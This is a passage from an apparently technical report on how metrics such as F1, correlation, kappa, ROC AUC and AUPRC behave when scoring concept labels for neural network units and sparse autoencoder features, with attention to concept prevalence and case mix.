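| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96, 100 | 59, 100 | borderline |
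| AUPRC, concept as truth | 99, 100 | 96, 89.5 | borderline |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting each variable's mean. Spearman correlation is correlation computed on the ranks of the values. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. In a top-and-random sample, half the inputs are the ones that activate the unit most strongly and half are chosen at random.

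Only five metrics pass. One is AUPRC with the unit's activity as the ground truth. The more familiar version, with the concept as the ground truth, narrowly fails because it cannot detect extra labels when a concept is present in half of all inputs.

Many common evaluations use metrics from the failing groups. Crowdworkers who judge whether a label fits a unit's most strongly activating images measure only PPV, so they cannot tell whether "dog" or "animal" is the better label. Evaluations that generate new images from a label mostly use ROC AUC with the concept as the ground truth, or the mean activation difference, and labels that are too narrow can score well on either.

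F1 passes because it combines two metrics with opposite weaknesses. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern with other harmonic means. Combining the two versions of balanced accuracy passed the simulated tests, but combining sensitivity with balanced accuracy (concept as truth) failed because neither metric detects labels that are too narrow.

F1 and IoU also did worse than their averages on the output units of the Places365 network, where they succeeded in only 57% of missing-labels tests, compared with 99% for correlation. Halving the marks changes F1 from 2a/(π + φ) to 2a/(π + 2φ), which makes little difference if the unit fires much less often than the concept occurs. A threshold that counted very few images as active could therefore explain the result. F1 and IoU were near-perfect on hidden units, but the researchers had defined the correct concept for these units as the one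 with the highest IoU, which favours both metrics.

### Most failures need a rare concept

The next table uses the simulated units to show how each metric's response changes with concept frequency. It lists how far the score fell when Oikarinen and colleagues damaged the label of a perfect detector. The columns give the share of inputs containing the concept.

| Test and metric | 0.499 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
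|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra labels** | | | | | |
| PPV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Balanced accuracy, activity as truth | 0.498 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation | 0.478 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| **Missing labels** | | | | | |
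| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 0.166 | 0.026 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.221 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation | 0.211 | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.148 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.335 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.503 |

PPV and sensitivity fail at every frequency. The other failing metrics in the table work well when the concept is common but fail as it becomes rare. Several have a success rate of 60% in the earlier table because they passed at all but the two lowest of the five frequencies.

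Balanced accuracy with the concept as the truth is an example. Suppose a perfect detector fires on a share π of inputs, and then half the marks disappear. Sensitivity stays at 1 because the unit still fires on every marked input. Specificity falls by only π/(2 − π), because the false positives are a share π/2 of all inputs, while the inputs without a mark are a share 1 − π/2. Balanced accuracy falls by half that amount. At π = 0.001 the loss is 0.00025, even though the label now misses half of what the unit detects.

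This metric is prevalence invariant, but that doesn't guarantee that it will reject a wrong label. A metric can give steady scores across probe sets and still barely penalize a label for being too narrow.

The real units followed the same pattern. Every concept in CUB200 appeared in at least 5% of images, and ROC AUC with the concept as the ground truth passed every missing-labels test there. On ImageNet, whose classes are much rarer, it passed for 21% of the output units in one network.

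The 0.001 cut-off and the number of marks added or removed affect the frequency at which a metric starts to fail, but not the basic division between metrics. F1 falls by a third at every frequency, whereas the loss in accuracy shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes rarer, so accuracy would fail under any cut-off at a low enough frequency.

Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random marks with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The five metrics that had passed before passed again, and some of the failing metrics did noticeably better. In the extra-labels test, PPV stayed at 0%, but balanced accuracy (activity as truth) rose from 0% to 65%, probably because a real parent category can be much more than twice the size of the original.

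### Units with known concepts

Rejecting a damaged label is easier than finding the right one in a long list. For a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts they already knew, mostly output units, each of which stands for one class or one token. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores close to 0. These are some of the averages over ten settings:

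| Metric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 0.809 |
| Sensitivity | 0.804 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| PPV | 0.672 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 |

The passing metrics rank highest, but F1 is only 0.01 ahead of sensitivity, which failed the missing-labels test on more than half of the real units. The averages also depend heavily on the available candidates. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as both units and candidates, PPV scored 0.999. It fell to 0.083 after the researchers added 400 broader categories, because a broad category always scores at least as well on PPV as a class inside it. A metric that doesn't penalize overly broad labels is therefore reliable only when the candidate list contains none. F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.876, and correlation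 from 1.000 to 0.940.

For common concepts, a failing metric can score higher than a passing one. On units trained to predict bird attributes in CUB200, ROC AUC with the concept as ground truth scored 0.896, compared with 0.888 for correlation and 0.639 for F1.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant shift in activations, a weakness that neither sanity test revealed. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of those bird-attribute units, the cosine similarity score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric changed. They recommend correlation instead, because the next layer can cancel an added constant, which makes the shift functionally unimportant.

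They describe passing the two sanity tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. They also warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden units, which people usually want to label. A hidden unit may have no single correct concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gives an example from a bird-recognition network, where one neuron's label described species and coloured birds when the candidates were whole-bird concepts, and parts of birds when the candidates were parts.

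### Why a passing metric can still change its answer

F1, IoU and correlation pass both sanity tests, yet all three switch from "dog" to "animal" between probe sets A and B. For F1, the reason is a simple rule about widening a label. Suppose the wider label adds a share s of inputs, and the unit fires on a fraction r of them. F1 then changes as follows:

2a / (π + φ) → (2a + 2rs) / (π + φ + s)

The new score is higher exactly when r is more than half the old F1. In set A, "dog" has an F1 of 0.914, so widening the label to "animal" would help only if the unit fired on more than 46% of other animals. It fires on 30%, so "dog" wins. In set B, "dog" has an F1 of 0.104, so any firing rate above 5.2% is enough, and "animal" wins easily. The winning label changes at about 3.7 other animals per dog, as long as animals are common enough for the unit's 0.1% background firing not to matter.

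This rule makes rare concepts vulnerable to their broader relatives, since their F1 is often low even when the unit detects them well.

The extra-labels test barely covers this situation. It marks random inputs as containing the concept, and a selective unit fires on very few of them, so F1 falls. An appendix by Oikarinen and colleagues gives the same condition for random marks, with r as the unit's firing rate on all inputs without the concept. The WordNet version uses related categories, but it tests the output units of a classifier, which are trained to separate each class from similar ones, so a hidden unit that fires on 30% of other animals is a harder case.

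### Labels that are too broad or too narrow in practice

Overly broad labels are a known problem in language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a neuron from OpenAI's 2023 study that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high simulation score, because every firing it was meant to explain fell on "stop" and the score gave little weight to the many uses of "stop" where the neuron stayed inactive. The paper warns that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

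The same paper checked for this with little compute by replacing written explanations with word patterns that a program can search for. One feature fired on 97% of the tokens that matched its pattern, but the pattern covered only 56% of the feature's firings, so the explanation was too narrow.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried something similar with written descriptions. They asked language models to turn the descriptions of some of their features into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. Roughly half the descriptions matched almost perfectly (F1 above 0.995), and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal. Most of the features were also simple, firing on particular words or punctuation, so labels for more abstract features may well be worse.

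They also describe a labeling error that no metric could detect. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score because it is correct for that data, even though it is wrong for ordinary text.

Testing a label on generated text can show that it is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature. It actually responded to material about the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit this narrower description activated it strongly.

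Some image units show the opposite error. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured how often labelled units in a scene classifier fired on images without their concept. A unit labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a road, fired on 96% of images of central reservations but also on 85% of images without one. Counting only activations above 60% of the unit's maximum reduced the 85% to 2.9%.

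Dalal and colleagues call the false positive rate an error margin, which ignores prevalence. Their "buffet" unit passed 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They infer that when the unit is that active, the verdict "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the share of wrong verdicts is 1 − PPV, which depends on how common buffets are. The unit fired at any level on 84% of buffet images. Even if all those firings were above the threshold, more than 93% of the verdicts would be wrong in a population where 1% of images contain buffets.

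When a language model does the scoring, the metric also affects which labels and features look best. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded explanations without changing their meaning, stable differences between features still accounted for 86% to 93% of the variance in simulation scores, but only 24% to 27% in fuzzing scores. Much of the variation in fuzzing scores therefore did not reflect lasting properties of the features. Comparisons of autoencoder designs also changed with the metric. On the smaller model, the largest gap they found between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations in simulation scores, but the same two designs had nearly equal fuzzing scores.

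### One description for many units

Every metric so far judges a label against one unit at a time, so the same label can win for many units. With a fixed list of concepts, labels must repeat once there are more units than concepts. McCann (2026) shows in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that people repeat labels even when they are free to write anything.

McCann analysed 722 sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had given each feature a short label by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features in 18 locations across the two models. The experts' notes show that these features differed. Some fired mainly in algebra or scientific text, and others predicted particular words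 such as "are".

The loss can be expressed in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If nₐ features share label a, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ nₐ bits to find the right one, so the average uncertainty is

H = Σ (nₐ / 722) · log₂ nₐ = 2.85 bits

The labels therefore supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

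McCann argues that detection tests cannot reveal this problem because they compare a label only with its own feature's activity. If two features fire on exactly the same texts and have the same label, they must get the same score. That is true, but the label then describes both features equally well, and the repetition may simply reflect a model that represents one concept in several layers.

When k features divide a concept between them, sharing a label but never firing on the same input, their sensitivities add up to at most 1, so the average is at most 1/k. A feature with a PPV of 1 and a sensitivity of 1/k has an F1 of 2/(k + 1). Ten such features would each have an F1 of 0.18 despite their perfect PPV. F1 can therefore reveal this kind of collision, provided that the probe data contain the whole concept.

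McCann proposes two remedies. The cheaper one divides a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same label, which would reduce the score for "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. This penalizes harmless duplicates as much as vague labels, and adding a single word to a label would avoid the penalty. The more thorough remedy compares the tested feature with the features whose activity is most similar. A language model sees pairs of texts, one that activates only the tested feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and uses the label to tell which is which. A label that fits both features equally would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection score.

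The 82.1% figure probably overstates how often labels collide in general, because the features come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which studied subject-verb agreement in language models, among other things. Almost all of the fifteen most common labels concern singular and plural forms or gender, as one would expect from features chosen for that task.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), 113 features with machine-written descriptions had 111 different ones. This small count points against McCann's expectation that machine-written labels collide even more. But the count includes only exact repeats as collisions, and different wording did not always mean a different concept. Several descriptions were variations on rating scales, such as "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5".

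## Metrics that try to correct for prevalence

The label that scores highest on F1, IoU or correlation can change when a concept becomes rarer in the probe data, even if the unit behaves the same way. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have proposed many scores to deal with this. Some subtract the agreement expected by chance, some leave prevalence out of the formula, and others recompute the score at a standard prevalence.

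### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa comes from studies in which two people classify the same cases, such as two doctors reading the same X-rays. It takes the share of cases on which they agree, Po, and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

For a unit and a concept, Po is accuracy. Pe is the accuracy that an unrelated concept with the same prevalence would have, which is πφ + (1 − π)(1 − φ). Kappa is therefore 0 for an unrelated concept and 1 for a perfect match.

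The two cases below both have 95% agreement. The letters are the cells of the four-cell table, as shares of all inputs.

| Concept | a | b | c | d | Po | Pe | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.26 |

In the rare case, the unit misses three-quarters of the inputs that contain the concept, and two-thirds of its firings are on inputs without the concept. Accuracy is still 95% because 94% of inputs have neither the concept nor any activity. Chance would produce 93.2% agreement, so the unit improves on chance by only 1.8 of a possible 6.8 percentage points.

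Kappa removes the credit that accuracy gives for cell d, but it still depends on prevalence. In terms of the four shares,

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [π(1 − φ) + φ(1 − π)]

For a rare concept, kappa adds almost no information to F1. When the concept and the unit's firings are both rare, d is close to 1 and bc is usually negligible, so kappa approaches 2a/(π + φ), which is F1. For the earlier example unit, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, kappa is 0.83 and F1 is 0.85 at π = 0.1. Both are 0.57 at π = 0.01, and at π = 0.001 kappa is 0.13 and F1 is 0.14.

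### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with invented tables of 100 cases.

The first paradox is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Two raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases have a kappa of 0.70 if each says "yes" about half the time, but 0.32 if one says "yes" to 90 cases and the other to 85. If they both say "yes" to 90 cases and each is the only one to say "yes" to five of the other ten, kappa is −0.05.

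The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they say "yes". Two raters who agree on 60 of 100 cases have a kappa of 0.13 if they say "yes" to 60 and 70 cases, and 0.26 if they say "yes" to 60 and 30. The second pair would agree less often by chance (46% against 54%), so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa.

The second paradox affects the choice between two labels with the same accuracy. If the unit fires on less than half of the inputs, kappa is always higher for the label with the more common concept, because that label's chance agreement with the unit is lower.

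### Adjusted kappas

Several alternatives change the chance term to avoid the first paradox. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets Pe to 0.5, which gives 2Po − 1. Gwet's AC1 uses Pe = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of π and φ. As a concept gets rarer, this term approaches 0, while kappa's approaches 1. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B, which is (a² + d²) / [πφ + (1 − π)(1 − φ)] when a and d are expressed as shares of the total.

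The next table shows these scores for the two cases above. The last column is for an unrelated concept with the same prevalence and firing rate as the rare case.

| Score | Common | Rare | Rare and unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

All three alternatives stay high in the rare case, but they are almost as high for a concept that has nothing to do with the unit. A label that matched no input would score even higher than the rare concept, with a PABAK of 0.94 and an AC1 of 0.97. PABAK is accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks labels in the same order. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider it a strength when a score stays close to the observed agreement, but this is a poor criterion for unit labels because cell d inflates the observed agreement.

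Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for always using AC1. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, which they consider the plausible value. However, one evaluator put four trials in the "community" category, another put six and the third put none, so all three never agreed that a trial belonged there. The kappa of 0.04 therefore better reflects whether the evaluators could recognise that category.

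A larger study had outside evidence about which score was right. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) compared hospitals' diagnosis codes with a thorough review of the same patients' charts for 4,008 hospital stays and 32 conditions. PABAK was at least 0.72 for every condition, which would suggest that all the codes were reliable, but kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.83.

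| Condition | Share of charts | Share of those cases coded | PABAK | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 8.31% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Weight loss | 3.74% | 13% | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Under the coding guidelines, staff were to leave out obesity and weight loss even when a chart mentioned them, since they might not affect treatment or length of stay. The codes were therefore bound to be poor for these two conditions. Kappa and F1 both reflected this, but PABAK did not.

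Chen and colleagues also found that kappa depended on how they sampled the records. For congestive heart failure, kappa was 0.76 in the random sample and 0.89 in a sample where half the records carried the code. They concluded that no single statistic was enough and recommended publishing kappa along with the prevalence and all four cells of the two-by-two table.

Statisticians still disagree about whether kappa's dependence on prevalence is a fault. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) summarises the two positions. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if the raters had made them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

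The reply is convincing for unit labels. If 99.9% of inputs lack a concept, even a low rate of false firings makes the unit a poor guide to where the concept is, and a low kappa reflects that. But the same unit would score higher on data where the concept is common, so the low value is not a fixed property of the unit.

### Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, so it is the correlation in the earlier tables. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers* recommends it for data where one class is rare and calls it "generally regarded as a balanced measure". However, the coefficient still falls as the concept becomes rarer.

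The reason becomes clear when its square is split into two factors:

correlation² = (Se + Sp − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Correlation is the geometric mean of Youden's index, which does not depend on prevalence, and precision + NPV − 1, which does. NPV, the negative predictive value, is the share of inactive inputs that lack the concept. When π falls from 0.1 to 0.001 for the example unit, Youden's index stays at 0.79 but the second factor falls from 0.88 to 0.07, so correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.24.

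Kappa and correlation have the same numerator apart from a factor of 2. When the match is better than chance, kappa is never higher than correlation, and the two are equal when π = φ. In the rare case above, both round to 0.26. They differ more when the concept is much rarer or much more common than the unit's firings. For the example unit at π = 0.001, where φ is about 0.011, kappa is 0.13 and correlation is 0.24.

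### ROC AUC and balanced accuracy

ROC AUC and balanced accuracy do not depend on prevalence when the concept is treated as the ground truth. Having few examples of the concept in a sample makes the estimate noisier, but no higher or lower on average.

However, these scores can be excellent even when false firings far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs contain a concept. The unit activates more strongly on all 100 than on 99% of the other inputs, but even more strongly on the remaining 1%, which is 999 inputs. ROC AUC is 0.99, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.05. The unit's 999 strongest activations are all on inputs without the concept, so someone who looked only at those examples would never think of this label.

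Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. With a threshold just low enough to include all 100 concept inputs, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.99, so balanced accuracy is 0.995 while PPV is 0.09.

### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves

Examples like this have led many researchers to prefer precision-recall curves for rare classes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead because readers misinterpret specificity. When a class is rare, PPV can be very low even at 99% specificity.

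Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the ROC curve is robust to class imbalance. They support this with simulations and a real case. In their view, critics of the ROC curve have misunderstood how it differs from the precision-recall curve.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make the difference precise. In this report's notation, their first theorem is:

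ROC AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / φ(t)]

Here t is the unit's activation on a randomly chosen input with the concept, and E is the average over such inputs. FPR(t) is the share of inputs without the concept whose activation exceeds t, and φ(t) is the share of all inputs whose activation exceeds t. The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, which the first theorem also uses. By Bayes' rule, PPV at threshold t equals 1 − (1 − π)·FPR(t)/φ(t).

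Both areas therefore average the false positive rate over the same thresholds, but AUPRC first divides it by the firing rate φ(t). False positives therefore lower AUPRC more at high thresholds, where few inputs exceed t. In the example above, FPR(t) is always 0.01, which hardly lowers ROC AUC. But φ(t) is also about 0.01, so the ratio is close to 1 and AUPRC is close to 0.

Their second theorem concerns ranking mistakes, which are neighbouring pairs where an input without the concept ranks just above one with it. Suppose ten inputs are ranked from strongest to weakest activation, and only the second and tenth contain the concept. ROC AUC is 0.44 and AUPRC is 0.35. Swapping the first and second inputs raises ROC AUC to 0.50 and AUPRC to 0.60. Swapping the ninth and tenth also raises ROC AUC to 0.50, but raises AUPRC only to 0.36.

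McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between ROC AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, whether or not the positive class is rare. AUPRC suits cases where false positives do the most harm, because it gives the most weight to errors near the top of the ranking. It gives too little weight to errors near the bottom, which matter more when missed cases do the most harm. When nobody knows which mistakes are more harmful, they prefer ROC AUC because it treats all mistakes equally. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, and found that authors often made it without a citation or credited it to papers that had not argued for it.

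AUPRC also favours groups in which the positive class is common. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues, the positive class made up 5% of one group and 1% of another. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved overall AUPRC, the first group benefited much more, and in one version the second group's ROC AUC fell. Choosing by overall ROC AUC improved both groups together. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where prevalences differed more, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly than ROC AUC did.

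The same could happen with unit labels. If a concept appears in 5% of code samples and 1% of news articles, the AUPRC over both will mostly reflect how the unit behaves on code. Still, interpretability researchers usually care most about what a strong activation means, so errors among the highest activations often matter most. A high ROC AUC is evidence that a unit carries information about a concept, but weak evidence that the concept describes the unit well.

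### INVERT's limits on concept frequency

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses ROC AUC in its labelling method, INVERT, which searches for the concept, or the combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, that the unit separates best from everything else. ROC AUC needs no activation threshold and no pixel-level annotations. It also has a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether activations differ between inputs with and without the concept.

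Because AUC does not depend on prevalence, a very rare concept can score highest and become a neuron's label. Bykov and colleagues suspected that some neurons in an image network responded to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the 50,000 probe images. One neuron's label then changed from "African chameleon" to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

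However, the search tends to choose concepts that are too narrow. With no limit on frequency, the best label was typically a single ImageNet class, covering 0.1% of the images. To see why, suppose a unit responds equally strongly to five such classes and ranks all of them above everything else. The correct label, which combines all five, has an AUC of 1. A label for just one of them has an AUC of about 0.998, because the other four classes make up only 0.4% of the inputs it is compared with. The difference is only 0.002, so a slightly stronger response to one class could reverse the result.

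INVERT therefore lets the user restrict the search to concepts whose prevalence lies between a minimum α and a maximum β, where β is at most 0.5. Bykov and colleagues show the effect on one neuron with labels of up to three terms:

| Label | Prevalence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| (Recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup, with α = 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.923 |
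| (Public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car, with α = 1% | 1.6% | 0.823 |

They call this a tradeoff between simplicity and precision, and found it in all four networks they tested, using 50 random neurons from each. The limits solve the problem of narrow labels by letting the user choose how broad a label should be, but the data don't determine the right choice. A minimum of 0.5% excludes the correct label for any unit that detects a single ImageNet class.

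In three ImageNet networks, INVERT identified the right class for 73% to 87% of output neurons, whose correct labels are known, compared with about 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. But each output neuron represents one narrow class, so a preference for narrow labels does little harm in this test.

### Scoring every concept at the same prevalence

Another approach is to measure sensitivity and specificity on the probe data, then calculate what PPV would be at a chosen reference prevalence π₀:

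PPV₀ = Se·π₀ / [Se·π₀ + (1 − Sp)(1 − π₀)]

The example unit has a PPV of 0.90 on data where π = 0.1 and 0.07 where π = 0.001. Adjusted to a reference prevalence of π₀ = 0.01, its PPV is 0.45 on both datasets. Normalised average precision makes this correction at every threshold and averages the results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used normalised average precision to compare how easily a simple classifier could learn the concepts in Broden and the scene classes that those concepts are supposed to explain. They set the reference prevalence to 1/365 because there were 365 scene classes. Without a common prevalence, the comparison would have partly reflected how often each concept appeared. The concepts were much harder to learn than the scene classes. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used five concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", that were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

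This correction works well for comparing one concept across datasets, but choosing between labels is harder. An example is the unit from the previous section that fires often on dogs and less often on other animals. Most animals in set A are dogs, but few in set B are. The table gives F1 as measured and as recomputed with both concepts at the same reference prevalence.

| F1 | Set A: dog | Set A: animal | Set B: dog | Set B: animal |
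|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.104 | 0.472 |
| At π₀ = 10% | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.826 | 0.472 |
| At π₀ = 1% | 0.678 | 0.843 | 0.363 | 0.442 |

The same label now wins in both sets, but the reference prevalence determines which one. "Dog" wins at 10% and "animal" wins at 1%. The comparison is also artificial, because "dog" and "animal" can have the same prevalence only in a population where every animal is a dog. A more sensible reference is each concept's own prevalence in the target population.

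The scores for "dog" still differ between the sets after the correction. Its false positive rate is 0.8% in set A and 3.1% in set B, because other animals make up more of set B's inputs without dogs. Adjusting π cannot remove that difference.

### The λ parameter in CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use a score with an adjustable penalty on common concepts. Their method labels units in image networks without human annotations. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, estimates how well each candidate word fits each probe image. The weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) between concept t and unit k is then

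WPMI = log p(t | Bₖ) − λ log p(t)

Bₖ is the set of images that activate the unit most strongly, and p(t | Bₖ) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that t fits all of them. The second term lowers the score of concepts that are likely to fit any set of images, and λ controls how much.

A simplified version with yes-or-no concept marks makes the role of λ clearer. For each active input, the score is log PPV − λ log π. Since PPV/π equals Se/φ, this can be rewritten as

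(1 − λ) log PPV + λ log Se − λ log φ

The last term is the same for every candidate label, so it does not affect the ranking. The score ranks labels by PPV at λ = 0, which favours broad concepts, and by sensitivity at λ = 1, which favours narrow ones. At λ = 0.5 it ranks them by the geometric mean of PPV and sensitivity, which is close to correlation when concepts are rare.

For the dog and animal unit in set B, increasing λ moves the winner from the common concept to the rare one:

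| λ | Dog (π = 0.2%) | Animal (π = 10.2%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.90 | −0.03 | animal |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.34 | animal |
| 1 | 3.32 | 2.25 | dog |

The rarer concept wins when λ is greater than

log(PPV of common / PPV of rare) / log(π of common / π of rare)

This threshold is 0.73 in set B and 0.35 in set A, so at λ = 0.6 the label would still change from "dog" to "animal" between the two sets. The sensitivity to λ also explains why WPMI passed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity tests with some parameter settings and failed with others, which led them to call it borderline.

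Oikarinen and Weng used λ = 0.6 for WPMI and λ = 1 for SoftWPMI, a variant that gives each of the top 100 images a slightly different weight. SoftWPMI labeled 95.0% of output neurons in an ImageNet network with exactly the right class, compared with 87.0% for WPMI and 15.9% for cosine similarity. They chose the WPMI settings that worked best on output neurons of that same network, so those settings may not be best for hidden neurons, which can respond to broader concepts.

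In the real method, Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) by averaging p(t | B) over all the neurons in the layer, not by measuring the concept's prevalence in the probe data. The method therefore penalizes concepts that fit many neurons' top images, which discourages repeated labels. A concept can also be chosen as a label even if it never appears in the probe data. With a probe dataset that contained no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons.

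At λ = 1, however, the average limits WPMI to at most log n for a layer of n neurons. A concept reaches that maximum if it fits the top images of no other neuron, even if it fits this neuron's images badly. A high score at λ = 1 is therefore evidence that a label is distinctive, but the label may still be inaccurate.

### Choosing a metric to fit the question

Medical imaging researchers have had similar difficulties evaluating software that finds tumours or classifies scans. For *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) brought together 62 experts, who identified 37 sources of error in the choice and use of metrics. They note, for example, that when the positive class is rare, a model with many false positives can still have very high balanced accuracy. They also asked the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions why they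 had chosen their metrics, and in 24% of cases the reason was common practice.

Their main advice is to choose the metric based on the research question and the properties of the data. Either ROC AUC or Youden's index is suitable for finding out whether a unit distinguishes a concept at all, or for comparing how well it does so in two datasets. Interpreting a firing calls for PPV, and choosing between the labels "dog" and "animal" calls for F1 or correlation. PPV, F1 and correlation should all be calculated with the prevalences of the target population.

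## When the mix of examples changes

Correcting a score for prevalence assumes that a unit's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every dataset, but they usually differ. Both depend on the case mix, meaning which examples of the concept a dataset contains and what its other inputs look like. Two image collections can have the same share of dog pictures, but those in one may be portraits and those in the other street scenes with a dog in the distance. Medical researchers call the effect of case mix on a test's accuracy the spectrum effect. It changes even scores that don't depend on prevalence, such as Youden's index and ROC AUC.

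### Sensitivity is an average

A unit rarely fires at one fixed rate on every example of a concept. Suppose a dog detector fires on 95% of dogs that fill the frame and 40% of dogs in the distance. Its sensitivity is the average of these rates, weighted by how common each kind of dog is:

Se = Σ wᵢ·rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of dog images that are of kind i, and rᵢ is the unit's firing rate on that kind. If 90% of the dogs fill the frame, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. If only 30% do, it is 0.565. The total number of dog images does not affect sensitivity.

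The false positive rate is the same kind of average, taken over the inputs without the concept:

1 − Sp = Σ vⱼ·qⱼ

Here, vⱼ is the share of those inputs that are of kind j, and qⱼ is the unit's firing rate on that kind. The dog detector will have a lower specificity on a collection with many wolves than on one with many teapots.

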